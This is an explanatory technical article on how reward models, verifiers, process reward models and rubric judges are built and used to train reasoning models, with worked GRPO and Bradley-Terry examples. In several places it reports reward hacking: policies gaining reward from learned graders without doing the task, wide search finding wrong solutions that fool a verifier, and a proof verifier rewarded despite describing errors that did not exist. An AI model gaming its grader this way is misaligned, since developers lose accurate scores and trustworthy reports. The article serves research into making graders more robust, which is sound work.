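# Third-party reward models and verifiers for training and evaluating reasoning systems

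## What graders do for reasoning models, and who supplies them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores each attempt, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A grader is anything that scores responses automatically, from a ten-line program to another large language model. Graders include reward models, which are trained to output a number for the quality of a response, and verifiers, which decide whether a response is correct. When the reward depends on checking that a response is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

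Many graders come from outside the laboratory that trains the policy. Other developers release them as open models, cloud providers charge for them by the query, and a growing industry sells problems with scoring included. The scores that the laboratory trains on or publishes then depend on someone else's work.

### One problem in the training loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. By convention, the language model being trained puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a simple pattern-matching rule can find it. The grader ignores the working and gives a reward of 1 if the boxed number matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

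Suppose the policy writes eight responses. Two end in 77. Three count 1 as a prime and end in 78, two leave out 19 and end in 58, and one leaves out 2 and ends in 75. The two that end in 77 get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

To learn from these, the training method needs to know whether a response did better or worse than this policy usually does on this problem. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict that. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the group's own average as the yardstick. Each response receives an advantage:

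A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the response's reward, m is the mean reward of its group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages sum to zero. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and gives +1.62 and −0.54.

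The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two correct responses and lowers it for every token in the other six. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. GRPO therefore also lowers the probability of correct steps in wrong responses. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the individual steps of responses to 500 problems, and it marked 51.5% of the steps in the wrong responses as correct.

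It still works with enough repetition. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

How hard the update pushes depends on how many of the eight responses succeed:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
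|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, a correct response gets the largest advantage when it is the only correct one in its group. Koyluoglu (2026) proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the spread of its rewards, so the group as a whole contributes most when half its responses are correct.

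In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the formula is zero for every response and implementations set the advantage to zero. The laboratory has paid for eight responses whose rewards give the update no direction. This can happen even when the problem is a good one. A policy that solves a problem with probability p gets all eight responses right or all eight wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 10% when p is 0.25 and about 85% when p is 0.02.

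Groups in which every response gets the same grade are common. Koyluoglu ran a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training, and on 51.4% of them its answers were all right or all wrong. Yu and colleagues examined training logs, also with groups of eight, and found that the share of steps with no spread in grades rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, which restores the training signal but requires generating more responses.

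### Choosing an answer and scoring a benchmark

Graders are also used in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N responses and the user sees only the one the grader scores highest. Two of the eight responses to the primes problem give the correct answer, 77, so the user gets a correct answer if the grader ranks either of them first. Majority voting, which needs no grader, would return 78, by three votes to two. There is no answer key for a question a user has just asked, so best-of-N usually relies on a learned grader.

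Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, made this method central to mathematical reasoning. They trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. With their smaller verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to the wider search eventually finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

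*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing among eight responses per problem from the open model Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 AIME, a single response was right 69.2% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 86.7% of the problems, which is the highest score any selector could reach. Majority voting scored 76.7%. A small model that the team trained to read all the candidates and pick the best scored 78.3%, a lead over voting that is within the run-to-run variation. On HMMT, another contest, the selector scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for voting and a possible maximum of 56.7%.

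To get a benchmark score, the developer runs the policy on a fixed set of problems, has the grader mark the responses, and averages the marks; the policy in the example earns 25% on the primes problem. Often the same grader has already supplied the training reward. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same set of verifiers for training and evaluation: exact string matching for one question set, a mathematical equivalence checker for others, test cases for code, and, for factual questions, a small language model that answers yes or no. A policy that has learned a quirk of its grader will look better than it is when that grader also marks the test, so the researchers had two judges from other model families mark some of the responses again.

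### From answer keys to rubric judges

Graders differ in how much of their verdict a person wrote down in advance and how much a model learned.

An answer checker uses fixed rules, not a trained model, to extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Plain string matching would reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so developers use programs such as Math-Verify, an open-source library that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

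Unit tests and proof checkers run the response. Lambert's example is a function for the Fibonacci numbers with three tests, on inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that is wrong only at 11 would pass all three. The usual reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of a formal proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

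A reward model's verdict comes from training, usually on pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked the better one. The open Skywork-Reward-V2 models, for example, each take a question and a response and output a single number. They need no answer key, so they can score essays as well as proofs. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses a process reward model, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This means that a good step is not always penalised when the solution fails.

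Trained verifiers are language models that judge only whether an answer is correct. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents one that its developers built for both evaluation and training, because matching rules become less reliable as the range of subjects widens. In the developers' own test, policies trained against it with GRPO did better than policies trained against Math-Verify.

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a response against a list of weighted criteria, which another model has often written. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one open model writes three to five criteria for each of 2,560 user requests, and a second scores eight responses per request against them. The second model also grades the trained policy on the benchmarks, so a higher benchmark score could mean better writing or a closer fit to what that model scores highly.

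Developers tend to trust a grader less the further it departs from fixed rules. The DeepSeek team kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without doing the task. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, also put mathematics and code first and the preference reward last, but it ran a rubric judge of instruction following early without serious hacking. The recipe ordered rewards by how easily a policy can game them, and the kind of grader is only a rough indicator of this.

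### Two ways to be wrong

A grader that accepts or rejects responses can err in either direction:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | True positive | False negative |
| Response is wrong | False positive | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses (the bottom row) that the grader accepts. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses (the top row) that it rejects. A reward model outputs a number, so these rates apply to it only after someone chooses a cut-off.

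Each rate has its own denominator, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong also depends on how often the policy is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on a set of 500 competition problems in which a language model acting as verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%. In the group with two correct responses and six wrong ones, a verifier with those rates would accept an average of 1.7 correct responses and 2.0 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards would go to wrong responses. A rule-based checker on the same 500 problems rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones.

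Both rates also depend on what the developer counts as "correct". A response that includes 9 as a prime and omits 2 and 7 still arrives at 77. Accepting it is a true positive if the developer wants right answers, but a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, and an answer checker can't detect that kind of false positive.

### What "third-party" covers

A grader is third-party relative to a policy if an organisation other than the policy's developer made any part of the grader that determines the score. That part may be a program, model weights, an answer key, a rubric or the labels used to train a reward model.

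Open-weight graders are the easiest to obtain. A laboratory can download one, keep it fixed and examine it. The Rufus-Air team used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward for its last training stage instead of building its own. A hosted judge stays on its provider's servers and returns only its output. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a recipe for training Thai-language models on an academic budget, used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as a hosted judge, with its decision on correctness as the reward. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares both kinds of grader as training rewards: a Skywork model and a rubric judge that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

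Companies also sell tasks. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at laboratories and at startups in this trade. They describe a task as a prompt with a grader, usually inside an environment, which is the software in which the policy acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. The buyer may use the task for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking or as a source of worked examples, and the seller does not always know which. Sellers include Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to deal mainly in human-labelled data. Labels and rubrics that a laboratory buys also count as third-party supply, even if it trains the reward model itself.

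Outside benchmarks are the last item on the list, since each comes with its own answer key, test suite or judging instructions. A single grader can combine in-house and outside elements. DeepSeek built its reward model for helpfulness in-house, from 66,000 pairs of responses that its own earlier model had compared, but the prompt for those comparisons followed the format of Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark.

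Developers use third-party graders mostly for practical reasons. The Rufus-Air team commissioned no new human annotation, so groups that cannot pay for annotation could use its recipe. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, larger laboratories use vendors for speed, because a vendor that already has experts can staff a project faster than the laboratory can hire. Companies like Salesforce or Slack know the quirks of their own software better than any AI developer does. Public benchmarks also allow comparison with other models, which private tests do not. However, a laboratory that builds its own tasks avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret, and one founder had recently seen substantially more of this in-house work.

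A task has to suit the policy, whoever builds it. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Even with a flawless grader, a task that is useful to one laboratory may therefore not improve another laboratory's model.

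## How reward models and verifiers are built

Almost every learned grader starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers collect responses, label them, and choose a loss, which measures how far the grader's output is from the label. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Labels can, for example, record which of two responses is preferred or whether a single response is correct, and the type of label determines what the grader's score means.

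### Reward models: learning from comparisons

For a reward model, the annotator usually just picks the better of two responses and does not have to say how good either one is. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that response A beats response B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

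This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives the annotator's choice.

Suppose two responses, A and B, explain why 1 is not prime, and the reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.3. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that the annotator prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and its gradient with respect to the two scores is about four and a half times as large as when A is chosen.

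The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every loss unchanged. A score of 1.8 therefore does not by itself mean that a response is good. This is not a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, or for best-of-N sampling, which needs only a ranking, but it matters when a developer wants a cut-off for accepting responses. The formula also cannot fit circular preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

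An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a reward model, a layer with a single output takes its place. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as

r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the final token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant that cancels out whenever two scores are compared. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, h has 4,096 entries. The model multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Training a reward model normally changes the rest of the network along with w, whereas a probe is a small classifier of this kind trained on a frozen model.

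The score is hard to explain even though this last step is simple. Nadaf ran the Skywork model on about 695 pairs of responses and found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network's layers. Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each part of the network. But when Nadaf swapped the parts' activity between the two responses, the parts with large contributions were not the ones that mattered most (rank correlation −0.26). Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list this opacity as a weakness of scalar reward models. They add that retraining a text generator to output a number can distort what it had learned, which makes it less reliable on unfamiliar data.

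### Verifiers: learning from right and wrong

A verifier's label concerns a single response, which is either correct or not. The verifier outputs a probability p that the response is correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so only one of the loss's two terms is nonzero. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the response is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, p is meant to be meaningful without a second response to compare. Some verifiers compute p with a linear layer like a reward model's. Others, as Pan and colleagues describe, use the probability that the language model gives to a word such as "yes".

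*CompassVerifier*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Macau, documents the whole process of building a verifier. The verifier reads a question, a reference answer and a response, then outputs one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect, or C for invalid, which covers refusals and responses that break off or repeat endlessly. The training loss is the negative natural log of the probability the verifier assigns to the right letter.

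A verifier trained on only one model's responses could easily misjudge responses that another model formatted differently. The team therefore collected about 1.3 million responses from 53 models to questions from 16 benchmarks. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response, and Math-Verify also judged some of the mathematics. The team discarded the responses on which these judges agreed, because they would add little to training. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the disputed responses under several different prompts, writing out its reasoning each time. When its verdicts on a response agreed, the team added the response and the verdict to the training set, which gave 54,420 examples. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses that remained in dispute, and 2,817 of these became the test set, VerifierBench.

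Most of the base labels came from DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, so any mistake it makes under every prompt enters the training set as a correct label. To counter this, experts checked 5,000 labelled samples and recorded why judgements had failed. The team turned the recurring causes into templates and used them to generate 24,294 more examples. For another 18,118, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in different notation, and a symbolic algebra program checked that their value had not changed. The full training set has 96,832 examples. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) version reached 84.0% accuracy on VerifierBench when trained on the base examples alone and 87.5% with both additions.

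Some of the test cases are simple for a careful reader. In one, the reference answer is 2√2 and the response gives √8, which is correct because the question did not ask for the simplest form. In another, a model alphabetizes 17 words but swaps "ocean" and "octennial", which makes the whole answer wrong. People examined the responses on which the models disagreed and found that most were wrong. The developers suspect that language-model judges are biased towards accepting responses.

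The main results count "invalid" as incorrect and average over four subject areas. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 83.4 |
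| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 87.7 |

Rejecting every response would have been right on 61% of the test items, so the accuracy figures make weak verifiers look better than they are. The selection of items makes the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 look worse, because a response entered the test set only after those models had failed to agree on it. The hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark by another group, allows a fairer comparison. CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7% on it, the best model from xVerify, an earlier family of trained verifiers, scored 83.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%. On VerifierBench, mathematics was the weakest subject even for the largest CompassVerifier model, at 84.1%.

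The team also used the verifier as a training reward. A small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 2.7% of the 2024 AIME problems before training, 8.9% after training against Math-Verify, and 21.2% after training against CompassVerifier-7B. The team had removed every training problem with an integer answer, the kind that rule-based checkers handle best, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary problem set. Training against Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with no verifier training, brought the score to 19.6%, but that model is more than four times the size of CompassVerifier-7B.

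### Process reward models: where step labels come from

Training a process reward model usually requires a label for every step of a solution, because a verdict on the whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong.

People can supply these labels by reading the solution and marking each step. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object to the cost of this and to the idea that a step is simply correct or incorrect. A mistaken step that the policy later abandons may have helped by ruling out an approach.

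The automatic alternative estimates labels from rollouts, which are completions that the policy samples from a given point. For example, a partial solution to the problem of summing the primes below 20 might list all eight primes. If the policy completes it eight times and seven completions reach the correct answer, 77, the step gets a label of 7/8, or 0.875. If a partial solution counts 1 as a prime and only one of eight completions reaches 77, the label is 0.125. This method requires an answer key but no annotators. The label measures this policy's chance of success from that point, so a stronger policy that often catches its own mistakes would give the same wrong step a higher label. Cui and colleagues estimate that this method needs about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses.

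Developers then train the process reward model on the step labels, using either cross-entropy or the squared difference between prediction and label as the loss. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that these losses make precise step labels critical, but such labels remain hard to obtain. According to Pan and colleagues, cross-entropy also treats each step as a separate problem, so the trained model may score the later steps of a solution highly even when the first steps were wrong.

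Implicit process rewards avoid step labels altogether. The grader is a second copy of a language model, and its score for a token is

r(token) = β × ln(p_trained / p_reference)

p_trained is the probability the trained copy assigns to the token, p_reference is the probability a frozen reference model assigns to it, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in Cui and colleagues' experiments. If p_trained is 0.50 and p_reference is 0.25, the token scores 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035, and if the two probabilities are swapped, the token scores about −0.035.

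A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, so the token scores add up exactly to a score for the whole response. The developer passes that total through a sigmoid and trains the copy with cross-entropy against a right-or-wrong grade for the response, which produces the token scores as a by-product. To lower the loss, the copy has to make correct responses more probable than the reference model does, and wrong ones less probable.

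*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested the idea with 33,000 mathematics problems and eight solutions to each. Adding step labels to the training data did not further improve the grader's selection of answers in best-of-N sampling. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same construction to agents, treating each action as a step. It trains the grader on pairs of attempts and shows that this amounts to a Bradley–Terry model in which each attempt's score is the sum of its step scores.

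PRIME, Cui and colleagues' method, trains an implicit process reward model during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generates four responses to each of 256 problems. A rule-based checker or a set of unit tests grades the responses, and PRIME uses the grades to update the reward model. It then updates the policy using both the grades and the reward model's token scores. After 240 steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on the grades alone. The method still depends on the checker or unit tests, because the token scores only distribute each response's grade over its tokens.

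Updating the grader during training was essential to keeping it accurate. Cui and colleagues also tried a process reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples and then kept fixed. It was accurate at first but became steadily less so as the policy changed, while the versions they kept updating became more accurate. The way step scores are used to update the policy also matters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up all future step scores lets a policy get a high total from a few steps with spuriously high scores. A method called PURE therefore credits a solution with its lowest step score.

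### Judges that reason before the verdict

A judge can also write an analysis before it gives a verdict. For supervised training, the developer collects written analyses, usually from a model, and fine-tunes the judge to reproduce them. For reinforcement training, the judge writes its own analyses and the developer rewards those that end in the right verdict, so only the verdict needs a label.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a 4B judge that had to pick the better of two short stories. Before training, the judge agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of a 32B model raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

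*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning. Given a question and any number of responses, the judge writes principles suited to that question, uses them to critique the responses and scores each response from 1 to 10. For the supervised stage, the team sampled many critiques on questions with a known best response. They discarded critiques that ranked another response first, as well as questions on which every critique ranked the best response first. In the reinforcement stage, the judge received a reward of +1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

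A judge of this kind can write a different critique each time, so its developers can sample several and add up the scores. Liu and colleagues also used cross-entropy to train a scalar model, built on the same 27B base model as the judge, to predict whether a critique's conclusion is correct. They then discarded the half of the critiques that this model rated lower. The table below compares the 27B judge with a Bradley–Terry reward model that the team trained from the same base model on compatible data. The overall score is the average of four tests of picking the better response, one of which uses tasks with checkable answers.

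| Grader | Overall (%) | Checkable tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques with filter | 72.8 | 63.2 |

The reasoning judge was better overall, but the plain reward model beat it on the tasks closest to math and coding, even when the judge generated 32 critiques.

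In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof without a reference solution and lists the problems it finds. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs on the same scale. In training, the verifier earned 1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|, provided that it kept to the required format. Because this reward did not depend on whether the listed problems were real, a verifier that matched a mathematician's score of 0.5 earned full reward even if the error it described did not exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues tried to close this loophole.

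The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used these grades to train a second verifier that checks whether the criticisms are real and justify the score. The first verifier's reward became a product:

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

A correct score justified by an invented error now receives no reward if the second verifier gives the analysis a 0. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Those ratings were also part of the training reward.

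Checking a criticism is easier than finding an error, and the team used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and every problem it reports is put to a vote in the second check. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is upheld, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

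The verifier also served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model had to grade its own work, and 76% of its reward came from the proof and 24% from the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. Human experts, rather than the verifier, marked its contest solutions and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This score is better evidence for the verifier than the rise to 0.96, although it also reflects a great deal of computation used to search for proofs.

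A judge that picks the better response more often can still train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues also used their judges to train policies, comparing reasoning judges trained with GRPO to judges that answer immediately, trained by supervised learning. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference labels more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from a 32B reference judge. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

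This result is tentative. The 32B judge answers without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the judges that also do so. When a different model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred those from the immediate judges' policies 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's policy began with the same line. The experiment covered only creative writing, which has no answer key, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or code.

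### Rubric judges

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the data company Scale AI built rewards for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria that a judge should be able to check independently of one another. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the error.

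A judge then decides separately whether the response satisfies each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind has a total weight of 3.9. A response that misses one essential criterion and satisfies the rest earns 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward in RLVR.

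In the other version, the judge sees all the criteria at once and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall, but it doesn't record which criteria a response failed. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question.

To find out where good criteria come from, the team trained the same 7B model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on another 1,000. All the rubric rewards in this experiment used the single rating.

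| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers trained a worse policy than rubrics written with them, scoring 32.0% against 35.9%. They were hardly more useful than showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. With references, the model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own, but someone still had to supply good answers. Liu and colleagues similarly found that asking GPT-4o to write its own principles before judging difficult chat responses moved its accuracy from 76.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% only with principles that had already led to the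 right verdict, and selecting those requires knowing the verdict.

Developers can combine rubrics with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used correctness checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

### What each type costs to run

Graders differ in running cost mostly because some write more text than others. A language model can process all the tokens of a response in parallel, but it has to generate its own output one token at a time.

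| Grader | Work per response | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One reading | None |
| CompassVerifier | One reading | One letter |
| PRIME | Two readings, plus an update of the grader in each round | None |
| DeepSeek-GRM with voting | 8 to 32 critiques, each of which can cover several responses | Principles, critiques and scores |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 on its hardest problems | 64 analyses | A list of problems and a score each time |
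| Rubric judge, separate criteria | 7 to 20 judgements | One decision per criterion |
| Rubric judge, all criteria together | One judgement | One rating |

Using more computation per response can still be worthwhile. Cui and colleagues measured 680 seconds per training step with PRIME, compared with 531 without the process rewards. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so the total time fell by about half. Liu and colleagues found that 32 votes from their 27B judge roughly matched a single judgement from a 671B model on one benchmark, so a laboratory without the hardware for the larger model could use repeated votes from the smaller one to get similar accuracy.

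Over a whole training run, graders differ greatly in how many judgements they make. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million responses, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. A reward model would read each response once. A rubric judge that checks 7 to 20 criteria separately would make 37 to 106 million judgements, and if it were a hosted model, the laboratory would pay its provider for each one.

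## How few labels a simple scorer needs

A developer can fit a usable linear probe with a few thousand labels, far fewer than a trained verifier such as CompassVerifier needs. The probe predicts a verdict from the activations of a frozen model, and it takes less compute to run than a judge that writes out its verdicts.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether responses satisfy the criterion "explains why 1 is not prime". The developer writes a prompt containing the question, one response and the criterion, and ends it by asking whether the response satisfies the criterion. The developer then runs the frozen model on the prompt once, without generating any text, and records the hidden state h at the last token. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

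After doing this for every labelled example, the developer fits a logistic classifier to the recorded vectors. The classifier computes w · h + b, as a reward model does, then applies a sigmoid to get p, the estimated probability that the response satisfies the criterion. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, as for a verifier, but changes only w and b, which together contain 2,049 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developer then uses a separate set of labelled examples, the development set, to choose which layer to take h from and how high p must be to count as a "yes".

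### Why a small number can be enough

If the frozen model already represents whether a response meets the criterion, the labels are needed only to find the direction in its activations that separates responses that meet it from those that don't. The model does not have to learn from the labels what a prime number is or what counts as an explanation.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an error rate for linear reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

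error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C is a constant. The error is the root-mean-square gap between the estimated and true score differences over the training pairs. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. A probe for single responses uses one activation vector instead of the difference between two, so its rate has the same form.

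The result depends on the strong assumptions that the true reward is a linear function of known, fixed features of limited size, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to that reward. It therefore covers a frozen model with a new last layer, but not a reward model whose developers retrain the whole network. C also grows quickly with the range of possible scores. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

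The bound is too loose to be useful for the probe above. With 2,048 features and 1,500 labels, the square root is about 1.2 even before multiplying by C. Yet a probe of that size can work well with that many labels, probably because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If 100 directions carried nearly all the variation, d would effectively be 100 and the square root would fall to about 0.26.

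### Small models as rubric judges

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well probes work as rubric judges. They took 1,500 science questions, averaging about 7.5 criteria each, from the dataset Gunjal and colleagues built for *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each question had two responses, the dataset's reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o labeled whether each response satisfied each criterion. They used 1,000 questions for training, 200 for development and 300 for testing.

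They compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same frozen model: having it write the verdict, comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and fitting a probe. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | "Yes" against "No" | Probe |
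|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

A probe on the smallest model agreed with GPT-4o more than the largest model's written verdicts did. The 1.7B model's written verdicts were often too lenient, with false positives making up 33.7% of all its decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For example, one response named hydrogen fusion as the energy source of stars but did not explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict passed the response on the criterion requiring that explanation, while the probe did not.

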